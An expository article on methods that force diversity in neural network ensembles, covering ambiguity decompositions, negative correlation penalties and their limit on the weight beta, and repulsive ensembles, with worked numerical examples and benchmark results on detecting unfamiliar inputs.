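# Forcing diversity in neural network ensembles: penalties, random priors and the evidence on whether they work

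## What ensembles are and how their disagreement is measured

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that learn the same task and make a joint prediction, usually the average of their separate predictions. An ensemble tends to make fewer errors than one member alone. It also provides a signal that a single model lacks, because when members give different answers to the same input, the training data probably did not settle the answer. Identical members would provide neither benefit. Neural networks that start training from different random weights already end up somewhat different, but since the 1990s researchers have also tried to force them further apart, for example by penalising agreement during training or building a fixed random component into each network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, describe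 both the need for forced diversity and its benefit as debated, especially for large models.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have proposed dozens of diversity measures for classifiers and don't agree on which is right. Two experiments can therefore both find more diversity while measuring different things.

### The deep ensemble

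The usual baseline is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks' predictions. It consists of several networks (they suggest five) with the same architecture. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the whole training set, in its own random order. At test time, the ensemble averages the probabilities that the networks assign to each class. The original method also had an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which later work often leaves out. In the paper's experiments, giving each network a resampled part of the data, the classic way to make members differ, made results worse.

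So an unforced deep ensemble has two sources of difference, the initial weights and the order of the data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied them separately and found that both contribute, with initialisation the larger of the two. Data order mattered more at higher learning rates. (There is a little hardware noise as well. With both sources held fixed, repeated runs on a graphics processor still did not give exactly the same predictions, whereas runs on Google's TPU chips did.)

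Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, two networks together misclassified 20.5%, five 19.1% and ten 18.7%. Adding the second network reduced the error by 1.7 percentage points, while adding the sixth through tenth reduced it by only 0.4 in total.

### Why averaging helps

For regression with squared error there is an exact answer, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, supplied. Write fᵢ for the prediction of member i, f̄ for the average prediction and y for the truth. Then, at any single input,

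(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's error. The first term on the right is the average error of the members, and the second is the ambiguity, the spread of the members around their mean. The equation follows from writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

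Suppose two members predict 8 and 12 and the truth is 11. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, so the average member error is 5. The mean prediction is 10 and each member lies 2 away from it, so the ambiguity is 4. The ensemble's error is 5 − 4 = 1, which equals (10 − 11)².

Since the ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members. It can be larger than the best member's error. If the truth had been 12, for example, the second member would have been exactly right and the ensemble off by 2. The ambiguity does not depend on the truth y, so unlabelled data are enough to measure it.

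Under the identity, a rise in ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error only when the average member error rises by less. If the two predictions move out to 5 and 15 while the truth stays at 11, the ambiguity rises from 4 to 25 and the average member error from 5 to 26, so the ensemble's error is still 1. Wood and colleagues add that people often cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work, although in this form it holds only for squared loss and a plain average.

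A second formula concerns correlation. Treat each member's prediction as a random quantity, random because the training sample, the initial weights and the data order could all have come out differently. Let it have variance s², and let every pair of members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of M members is then

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

because the sum of the predictions contributes M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs², and averaging divides the total by M². Take M = 5 and s² = 1. With ρ = 0.8 the average has variance 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, so five networks buy a reduction of 16%. With ρ = 0.4 the variance is 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52. Adding members shrinks only the second term. At ρ = 0.8 an infinite ensemble would still have a variance of 0.80, while two members at ρ = 0.4 already get down to 0.70.

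Members of a deep ensemble train separately but on the same data, so they share many mistakes and ρ is above zero. A method that lowered ρ could therefore reduce the variance of the ensemble's average more than adding members would. This is the simplest argument for forcing diversity, and it assumes that lowering ρ leaves s² unchanged. It also applies only to variance, because averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share.

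Wood and colleagues show that an ensemble's expected loss equals the unavoidable noise, plus the average bias of the members, plus their average variance, minus the diversity, where diversity is the expected ambiguity. They prove this for squared error, cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) and several other losses, provided that the rule for combining predictions matches the loss. For cross-entropy, the matching rule is a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, but most deep ensembles use a plain average.

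Diversity is subtracted in the formula for the ensemble's loss, but increasing it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed. When Wood and colleagues added more regression trees of a fixed depth to an ensemble, bias and variance stayed constant and the growing diversity term accounted for the whole improvement. When they kept ten trees and varied the depth, all three terms changed. They also compared ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units each) and larger networks (100 each) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The small networks were clearly more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks performed better because its members had much lower bias and variance.

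The trade-off can also favour members that are individually less accurate. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear learners exactly. They found that large ensembles gain from members that overfit, or follow the noise in their training data too closely, because averaging removes much of the resulting error.

### Measures of disagreement

Four measures of disagreement are common in this literature. The simplest is the fraction of inputs on which two members predict different classes, averaged over pairs of members. The second is the variance of the members' outputs at a given input, called the ambiguity in regression.

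The third needs a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes. For example, a blurred digit may be a 1 or a 7, and no further training will settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can in principle reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the chosen model class and features. For a classifier, the usual split uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction reflects both kinds of uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' own predictions represents the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part.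 As Fredsgaard and Schmidt note, this difference equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction, so it measures how much the members disagree.

The fourth measure is the diversity term. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, define it for any loss as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the averaged prediction. It is also called the Jensen gap and, for squared error, the ambiguity. With the Brier score, which is squared error on class probabilities, it is the variance of the probabilities across members. With cross-entropy and averaged probabilities, it is the average of log(p̄/pᵢ) over the members, where pᵢ is the probability member i gives to the correct class and p̄ is the mean of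 the pᵢ. Jeffares and colleagues show that for every twice-differentiable loss, the term is a spread of the members around the ensemble's output, weighted by the curvature of the loss.

The measures can rank the same predictions differently. The table shows their values for two members and two classes, A and B, using cross-entropy loss and base-2 logarithms.

| Probability of A (first, second member) | Labels differ | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Entropy of the mean minus mean entropy | Diversity term if A is true | Diversity term if B is true |
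|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | yes | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.6 | no | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.70 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | no | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label rate does not reflect confidence. It is the same in the first two rows, and it is zero in the third, where one member is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing. The entropy of the mean, which some work reports by itself as "uncertainty", is nearly the same in the first and last rows, although the members agree completely in the last.

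Subtracting the mean entropy fixes that, but the difference stays small when the members are unsure in different ways, as in the second row. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism of the measure for problems with many classes. One alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over pairs of members. This average responds more strongly to disagreement, but it has no upper limit, and one member that gives a class a probability near zero can dominate the score.

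Variance depends on the scale of the outputs. To compare regression tasks, *LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ensembles whose members share most of their weights, divides the ambiguity by the variance of the target values. Variance can also be the same whether the members split into two groups or spread out evenly, so it does not show the shape of the disagreement.

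The diversity term is the only one of the four that connects directly to the ensemble's loss. For cross-entropy with averaged probabilities, computing it requires labels, and the third row shows how much the label can matter. It also depends only on the probability each member assigns to the correct class. If two members both give the correct class 0.6, and one puts the other 0.4 on "cat" while the second puts it on "dog", the term is zero.

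When an ensemble decides by majority vote and is scored by counting errors, the same disagreement can help or harm, depending on the correct label. Suppose three members vote on a question with two possible answers and split two to one. If the majority is right, the average member error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0, so the disagreement helps. If the majority is wrong, the average member error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1, so the disagreement harms. Wood and colleagues prove that, when errors are counted this way, the effect of diversity depends on the label and can be negative under any voting rule.

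Accuracy distorts the comparison between ensembles as well. Poor classifiers disagree more for a trivial reason, namely that there are many ways to be wrong. Fort and colleagues work out how often two classifiers would differ if their predictions were uncorrelated. With accuracies a and a* and C classes, the rate is

(1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover inputs that exactly one classifier gets right, and the third covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. For ten classes, two classifiers with 90% accuracy would differ on about 19% of inputs, and two with 64% accuracy on about 58%. These are the accuracies of the strongest and weakest networks that Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A penalty that only made the members less accurate could therefore triple the measured disagreement. To correct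 for this, Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement rate by the error rate, which gives roughly 1.9 and 1.6 for the two pairs. The correction is rough, but a disagreement rate is almost impossible to interpret without the members' accuracy.

### Weights, functions and unfamiliar inputs

All of these measures compare what the members compute. Their weights can also be compared, and some methods push members' weights apart, but different weights can define the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network with one hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights, possibly by a lot, but leaves the output for every input unchanged. An ensemble of such reshuffled copies would have varied weights but behave as a single network.

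In practice, too, networks with very different weights can make similar predictions. Fort and colleagues started from one trained network and generated others from it, for example by taking random steps in weight space or switching off random units. Some of these networks were relatively far from the original in weight space but made similar predictions. Networks trained from separate initialisations had nearly orthogonal weight vectors and also differed in their predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) uses a common picture of this, a landscape whose height is the loss. In this picture, members of a deep ensemble settle in different basins, while methods that need less compute tend to sample around the bottom of one.

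Measured disagreement also depends on the choice of inputs. Near the training data, every good member has to give roughly the right answer, so there is little room to disagree without being wrong. Far from the data, members can disagree without losing training accuracy. Researchers test this with out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. Five independent networks diverged from their mean prediction by 0.384, on a measure proportional to the entropy difference above. Five networks from a single training run diverged by 0.153, and those from the narrowest of the sampling methods by 0.034.

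Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran a similar test, training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose as they added members, which is desirable for unfamiliar inputs. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks can agree on an unfamiliar input because they all make the same reasonable mistake.

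### Two reasons to want more diversity

People force diversity to improve the ensemble's average prediction and to make disagreement a better guide to uncertainty. A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. Krogh and Vedelsby already had both aims, and used the ambiguity to estimate an ensemble's error and to choose which new examples to label.

A method that makes members disagree only far from the training data barely changes the averaged prediction on an ordinary test set, which is drawn from the same source as that data. The method therefore looks useless on the test set, though it may be well suited to flagging strange inputs. Another method might decorrelate small errors on familiar inputs and lower the test error, but leave the members in full agreement on everything unfamiliar. Disagreement can also be too large for its purpose. To work as a warning signal, it has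 to be high where the ensemble is likely to be wrong and low elsewhere, so raising it everywhere by the same amount adds no information.

The ambiguity identity gives the amount by which the ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average, but no similar identity relates disagreement to the ensemble's own error. In the earlier example with predictions of 8 and 12, the ambiguity is 4 whether the truth is 11 or 20, but the ensemble's squared error is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. The ensemble's error therefore has to be measured on inputs of the kind one cares about.

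The scores don't always move together, even when diversity isn't forced. On the Energy regression benchmark, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets a spread of predictions from one network by switching off random units at test time. The deep ensemble had a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66) but a better negative log-likelihood (1.38 against 1.99), which also penalises misplaced confidence. Lower is better on both. They attributed the larger error to training their networks for likelihood rather than squared error. Choi and colleagues raised the rate of differing labels on one dataset from about 1% to between 14% and 17% by changing two design settings, but whether the predictions also improved depended on the dataset.

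## Theory of penalties and repulsion between members

Two families of methods force ensemble members apart during training. A penalty makes each member's loss depend on the other members' predictions as well as its own. Repulsion adds a push away from the other members to each training step. Penalties came first, and their derivation for squared error is short.

### Negative correlation learning

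Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, trace the first algorithm of this kind to Rosen, who in 1996 trained networks one after another. In the notation of the ambiguity identity, each new network i minimised

½(fᵢ − y)² + λ(fᵢ − y) × Σ(fⱼ − y)

where the sum runs over the earlier networks j. The added term is positive when the new network errs in the same direction as the earlier ones do in total, and negative when it errs in the opposite direction. The number λ sets its strength.

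In the late 1990s Liu and Yao trained all the networks at the same time and tried several penalties. The one that Brown and colleagues analyse puts the ensemble's mean in place of the truth:

pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × Σ(fⱼ − f̄), summed over all members j other than i

Liu and Yao's name for the method was negative correlation learning. The penalty looks like a measure of how member i moves with each of the others, but it is simpler than that. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the sum over the other members must equal −(fᵢ − f̄), and therefore

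pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)²

The average of pᵢ over the members is the negative of the ambiguity in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, so adding this penalty to the loss is the same as subtracting a weighted ambiguity term.

Brown and colleagues reached the same objective from the other direction. If the ensemble's error is what matters, they asked, why train each member on its own error? They took the ambiguity identity and put a weight, here called β, on its second term:

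average of ½(fᵢ − y)² − β × average of ½(fᵢ − f̄)²

Training follows the slope of this expression. For the output of member i, and leaving out a constant factor of 1/M, the slope is

(fᵢ − y) − β(fᵢ − f̄)

With β = 0, only the member's own error remains, so each member trains independently. With β = 1, the two fᵢ terms cancel and leave the ensemble's error, f̄ − y, which is the same for every member, so the members train jointly.

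In the earlier example, two members predict 8 and 12 when the truth is 11. With β = 0 the slopes are −3 and +1, so training moves the first member up and the second down, each toward 11. With β = 0.5 the slopes are −2 and 0, so the second member stays at 12 although it is wrong. With β = 1 both slopes are −1, so both members move up, the second away from the truth, because the mean of 10 is too low.

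Jeffares and colleagues show that, in regression, a positive β amounts to training each member independently on a shifted target. Rearranging the slope gives this target as y + (y − f̄)β/(1 − β). With a true value y = 11 and an ensemble prediction f̄ = 10, the target is 12 for β = 0.5 and 20 for β = 0.9. As β approaches 1, which corresponds to joint training, even a small ensemble error moves the target far from the data.

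Liu and Yao computed the slope as if f̄ stayed constant when fᵢ changed, although fᵢ is part of the mean. The mistake was harmless, because their update is still exactly the slope above, with λ in place of β. Brown and colleagues show that the correct derivative of the penalty, with a weight γ, gives the same update when λ = 2γ(1 − 1/M). For five members, γ = 1 corresponds to a diversity weight of λ = 1.6. Published penalty strengths must therefore be converted before they can be compared, and a value that looks moderate can be extreme.

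### The same objective for any loss

The ambiguity is the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss, so nothing ties the objective to squared error. Jeffares and colleagues write it for any loss as

L = average member loss − β × diversity term

and, since the diversity term is itself the difference between the two losses, this equals

L = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss

For convex losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the diversity term is never negative, so a positive β always lowers the objective when members disagree.

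The weight β also changes how closely the ensemble can fit its training data. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, connect diversity in negative correlation learning with a model's degrees of freedom, a measure of its capacity, and describe diversity as inverse regularisation. Ordinary regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, restricts what a model can fit, whereas raising β lets the ensemble fit more. At β = 0 each network has to fit the data alone, while at β = 1 the M networks train as one large network and need not fit the data individually. This is a reason to expect a higher β to help when members are too small for the task and to cause overfitting when they are already large.

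### Why the weight has to stop at 1

With β above 1, training can lower the objective indefinitely by making the individual members worse. Suppose two members output +c and −c when the truth is 0. The average member loss is c², while the ensemble predicts 0 and has zero loss, so the objective is (1 − β)c². With β = 1.5 this is −0.5c², which falls without limit as c grows. The ensemble's prediction stays correct, but each member's error keeps increasing.

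When β = 1, the objective is 0 for every c, so nothing in the loss keeps c small. This allows learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions that cancel in the average. When β = 0.9, the pair's loss is 0.1c², a tenth of the loss for the same spread under independent training.

Brown and colleagues had proved an upper bound for regression which, in terms of β, is M/(M − 1). For two members that allows any β below 2, and for five members any β below 1.25. The example above shows that such values can already fail. The older number is the answer to a narrower question, as a second example makes clear. Let one member output c while the other M − 1 stay at the truth, 0. The average member loss is c²/M, the ensemble's loss is c²/M², and the objective is

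(c²/M) × [1 − β(M − 1)/M]

This is positive when β is below M/(M − 1), so moving a single member away from the others raises the objective under the older bound. But moving two members away in opposite directions lowers it once β exceeds 1.

Jeffares and colleagues prove the tighter limit for every loss that can grow without bound, including cross-entropy. With any β above 1, the objective is unbounded below. In classification, where outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, this can happen when one member's probability for the correct class approaches 0. Suppose one of two members gives the correct class a probability near 1 and the other gives it one in a million. In natural logarithms, the average member loss is about 6.9 and the ensemble's loss, with a mean probability of one half, is 0.69. With β = 1.5, the objective is −2.4. If the second member's probability drops to one in a trillion,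 the objective falls to −5.9, although the ensemble's prediction hardly changes. The theorem doesn't cover the Brier score, which has a maximum.

### Other penalties on outputs

The diversity term is one of several quantities that people subtract from the loss. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compares it with three others for classifiers. Two of them use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the mean distribution minus the mean entropy.

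The one-versus-rest penalty, from Mishtal and Arel (2012), compares each member with the average of all the others and then averages the results. The uniform penalty, from Zhao and colleagues (2022), compares all members at once. It is also the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so training with it directly raises the estimate that people later treat as a warning. The remaining penalty, from Ortega and colleagues (2022), uses only the probabilities that members give to the correct class. It adds up their squared deviations from the mean and divides by 2(M − 1) times the largest of them.

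The table gives the size of each term, in base-2 logarithms, for three members that assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to class A in a two-class problem.

| Term subtracted from the loss | Needs the label | Value if A is correct | Value if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of true-class probabilities | yes | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| One-versus-rest Jensen–Shannon | no | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uniform Jensen–Shannon | no | 0.27 | 0.27 |
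| Diversity term | yes | 0.17 | 0.65 |

The Jensen–Shannon penalties reward this split equally whether the dissenting member is right or wrong. The diversity term rewards it almost four times as much when the confident majority is wrong as when it is right, and the dissenter helps the average most when the majority is wrong. With only two members, the Jensen–Shannon penalties are the same, because "the rest" is a single network.

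They also have an upper limit, which the diversity term lacks. For M members, the uniform version cannot exceed log₂M bits, so even a very large weight cannot drive the objective to minus infinity. Such a weight can still make the objective worse when members agree on the right answer than when they disagree.

If an ensemble averages its members' raw scores and then converts the average to probabilities, the diversity term for cross-entropy no longer depends on the label. Jeffares and colleagues give this term as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's.

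### The theoretical case for penalties

For squared error the ambiguity identity justifies the penalty directly. For cross-entropy, a similar guarantee follows from the form of the diversity term that Jeffares and colleagues derive. Expand each member's loss around the ensemble's prediction. The first-order terms vanish in the average. What remains for each member is half its squared deviation, multiplied by the curvature of the loss at some point between the member and the mean. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and its curvature is 1/p². No point between a member and the mean lies above the largest member probability, p_max, so the curvature is at least 1/p_max² and

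ensemble loss ≤ average member loss − (variance of the members' p) / (2p_max²)

The variance penalty in the table has nearly this form. The inequality is fairly tight when members disagree mildly but loose when they disagree strongly. If two members assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the correct class, the gain from averaging is 0.020, in natural logarithms, and the variance term guarantees 0.014 of it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.51 and the variance term guarantees 0.10.

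Masegosa (2020) and then Ortega and colleagues built variance terms into PAC-Bayes bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected loss on new data to at most the training loss plus a complexity term, with high probability over the draw of the training set. The complexity term grows as the collection of trained models moves away from a prior chosen before seeing the data, and it shrinks as the data accumulate. Traditional bounds limit the average loss of the members, which also limits the loss of their averaged prediction but ignores the benefit of disagreement between them. Subtracting a variance term accounts for that benefit, so minimising the bound favours members that fit the data and differ from one another. Wood and colleagues point out that Ortega and colleagues decompose an upper bound on the loss, and that the bound becomes an equality only for squared loss.

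The bias-variance-diversity decomposition of Wood and colleagues makes a stronger statement, since it is exact rather than a bound.

Neither result guarantees that pushing members apart will help, because the terms depend on one another. Brown and colleagues derived this dependence for regression. They write the members' average expected error as the squared average bias plus Ω, and the expected ambiguity as Ω minus the variance of the ensemble's prediction. Ω is the members' average variance plus the spread of their expected predictions around the ensemble's expected prediction. Subtracting the ambiguity from the member error cancels Ω.

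Ambiguity can therefore grow in two ways. It grows when the members' fluctuations become less correlated, which lowers the ensemble's variance. It also grows when Ω grows, but this raises member error by the same amount and leaves the ensemble's error unchanged. The earlier example, where predictions of 8 and 12 moved out to 5 and 15, was of the second kind. A penalty on ambiguity does not distinguish between the two.

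A PAC-Bayes bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the loss. Of two ensembles, the one with the lower bound can have the higher test loss, especially when the bounds are loose.

For classifiers, Abe and colleagues give a geometric reason why average member loss and diversity move together. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if every member already gives the correct class a probability near 1, no member can rise enough to offset a drop in another. Suppose two members both assign 0.99 to the correct class, and a penalty lowers one to 0.89. The average member loss rises from 0.010 to 0.063, but the diversity term rises only from 0 to 0.0014, so the ensemble's loss rises almost as much as the average member's. By contrast, two members at 0.5 can move to 0.6 and 0.4 without changing the ensemble's probability.

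Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so most of their predictions are like the first case. A penalty would be harmless there if it affected only the inputs the ensemble will get wrong, but Abe and colleagues observe that such a penalty would amount to a perfect error detector. If their argument is right, penalties should help small networks and hurt large ones. The argument applies only to outputs with a ceiling, since in regression a member can always move up to offset one that moves down.

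### Repulsion and the Bayesian posterior

Repulsion starts from a different view of an ensemble, as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior. The posterior is a distribution that gives each setting of a network's weights a probability based on how plausible it was beforehand (the prior) and how well it explains the data. A Bayesian prediction averages over this whole distribution instead of relying on a single best network. The average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, but a handful of networks can approximate it if their weights lie at well-chosen points in the distribution.

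A deep ensemble does not guarantee that. Each member moves toward a peak of the posterior independently of the others and stops there. Several members may end at peaks that encode the same function, and nothing makes the members spread out around a peak as the posterior does.

Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016, makes the members interact. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 when two members have the same weights and falls toward 0 as they separate. A common choice is

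k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h)

where wᵢ is the list of all weights of member i and h sets the range of the interaction. At each step, member i moves by the sum of two terms:

average over j of [k(wⱼ, wᵢ) × slope of the log posterior at wⱼ] + average over j of [(2/h)(wᵢ − wⱼ) × k(wⱼ, wᵢ)]

The first term moves member i uphill, using the slopes of all members and giving more weight to nearby ones. The second term, the repulsion, points from wⱼ toward wᵢ, so it pushes member i away from member j. The push is weak when the two members nearly coincide, strongest at a distance of √(h/2), and negligible when they are far apart.

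D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, object to the first term. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, and closeness in weight space says little about whether the slope at one member is useful to another. In their version each member follows its own slope, as in a deep ensemble, and only the repulsion connects the members. They also divide the repulsion by the local crowding:

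step for member i = slope of the log posterior at wᵢ − [Σⱼ slope of k(wᵢ, wⱼ)] / [Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

Both sums run over all members, and the slope of k is taken with respect to wᵢ.

The division is the correction that justifies the paper's title. Suppose a very large number of members have density ρ, and the posterior is π. If every member moves by the slope of log π minus the slope of log ρ, the members drift toward places where the posterior is high and away from places that are already full. They stop when the two slopes are equal everywhere, which happens when ρ equals π. This motion reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ρ and π by the steepest route. The density ρ is unknown, but placing a small kernel on every member and adding the kernels up gives an estimate. The slope of the logarithm of that estimate is exactly the fraction in the formula. D'Angelo and Fortuin conclude that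 the ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity, where the density estimate becomes exact.

Practical ensembles have five or ten members. With only one member there is no repulsion, and the method is ordinary training. A two-member example shows how rough the approximation can be for small ensembles. Suppose a model has one weight and its posterior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two members that follow the formula settle at +a and −a, and setting the step to zero gives k/(1 + k) = h/4 with k = exp(−4a²/h). For h = 1, a ≈ 0.52. No value of h gives more than about 0.53, and from h = 2 upward the two members coincide. The pair therefore shows at most about half of the posterior's spread. D'Angelo and Fortuin tie h to the median distance between members, so that it shrinks as they approach each other, and report that this worked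 better than a fixed value. They also tested two more elaborate estimates of the crowd's slope.

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, argue that in practice large networks have far more peaks than any ensemble has members, and random initialisation is already enough to put members on different peaks. Repulsion could still help a small ensemble by selecting peaks whose predictions differ, but the convergence theorem does not cover that selection.

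### Repulsion in weights and repulsion in outputs

Distance between weights is a poor measure of how much two networks' functions differ. Besides the reordering of hidden units described earlier, Steger and colleagues mention a symmetry of scale. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. A repulsive force can therefore move members' weights apart through such changes alone, without making their predictions more diverse. Distances also become less informative as the number of weights grows, since in high dimensions most points are about equally far apart.

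D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also define repulsion in function space, where the kernel compares members' outputs. Two members that compute the same function then count as identical, even if their weights differ. Each member computes its outputs on a batch of inputs, the kernel gives a force on those outputs, and the chain rule converts that force into a change in the weights.

Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, use this kind of ensemble in particle physics, where networks replace slow calculations of how likely a collision outcome is. They turn the rule into an ordinary loss by adding a term to each member's average loss. This term is the member's similarity to the other members, divided by the total similarity and by the number of training examples. Dividing by the number of examples lets members come closer together as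 the data grows, as they should, because the Bayesian posterior narrows.

A network's outputs, unlike its weights, depend on the input, and no batch can cover all possible images, so repulsion between outputs has to be computed on a sample of inputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin used batches of training data. This is convenient, but it pushes the members apart on the same inputs they are being trained to agree on, and does not directly control how much they differ on unfamiliar ones.

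### What repulsion did in tests

Weight repulsion and output repulsion gave clearly different results on small artificial problems. D'Angelo and Fortuin fitted a curve to two clusters of points separated by a gap. Deep ensembles and weight repulsion showed too little uncertainty in the gap. Output repulsion nearly matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the reference for the true posterior.

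They then trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, and on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test set and AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random test input, so guessing would give 0.5. The uncertainty score is either the entropy of the averaged prediction or the disagreement between members. The last column divides disagreement on unfamiliar inputs by disagreement on test inputs. Ranges cover the three ways of estimating the crowd's slope.

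| Training data and method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement | Disagreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, deep ensemble | 91.12 | 0.958 | 0.975 | 6.39 |
| FashionMNIST, weight repulsion | 91.20–91.31 | 0.960–0.968 | 0.970–0.979 | 6.36–6.61 |
| FashionMNIST, output repulsion | 91.19–91.26 | 0.969–0.971 | 0.978–0.980 | 6.89–6.95 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 85.55 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 1.67 |
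| CIFAR-10, weight repulsion | 85.64–85.90 | 0.832–0.838 | 0.725–0.735 | 1.63–1.66 |
| CIFAR-10, output repulsion | 84.76–84.89 | 0.791–0.795 | 0.752–0.758 | 1.72–1.75 |

These results only partly support D'Angelo and Fortuin's summary that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity. Weight repulsion raised accuracy a little on both datasets but lowered the disagreement ratio in five of six cases, which fits the suspicion that it separates weights more than functions. Output repulsion raised the ratio, with no loss of accuracy on FashionMNIST but a drop of about 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

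Repulsion also had a mixed effect on detecting house numbers in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It made disagreement a better signal, raising its score from about 0.736 to 0.755, but made entropy a worse one. The best score, 0.843, came from the entropy of the plain deep ensemble, without repulsion.

Hyper-deep ensembles, tested in the same experiments, also use no repulsion. Their members differ in training settings such as the strength of regularisation. These ensembles reached a ratio of 7.06 on FashionMNIST, higher than every repulsive method.

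Steger and colleagues argue that output repulsion performed poorly in earlier work because of where that work applied it. They tested this with a design that takes little compute: they froze a single trained network and used ten new final layers as the ensemble members, each a linear map from the network's features to the classes. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with epistemic uncertainty as the score for all the ensembles.

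| Where the members repel each other | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, scenes | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80.6 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| In the weights | 80.6 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| In outputs on the training images | 80.6 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| In outputs on training images cut up and shuffled | 80.6 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| In outputs on TinyImageNet | 80.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
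| Deep ensemble of five full networks | 83.3 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Weight repulsion had no effect. Repulsion on the training images lowered the detection score to 0.46, which means the members disagreed slightly more on familiar photographs than on house numbers, because training had pushed them apart on those photographs. Applying the same repulsion to TinyImageNet, a separate collection of unlabelled photographs, gave the best detection of house numbers in this comparison and barely changed accuracy. The deep ensemble was still nearly three points more accurate.

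The gain from TinyImageNet may also come from the extra photographs themselves, which the deep ensemble never saw. Shuffled training images avoid this problem because they require no new data, but with them the benefit was confined to scenes and textures. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that repulsion will not help if the chosen inputs do not cover those the model receives in use.

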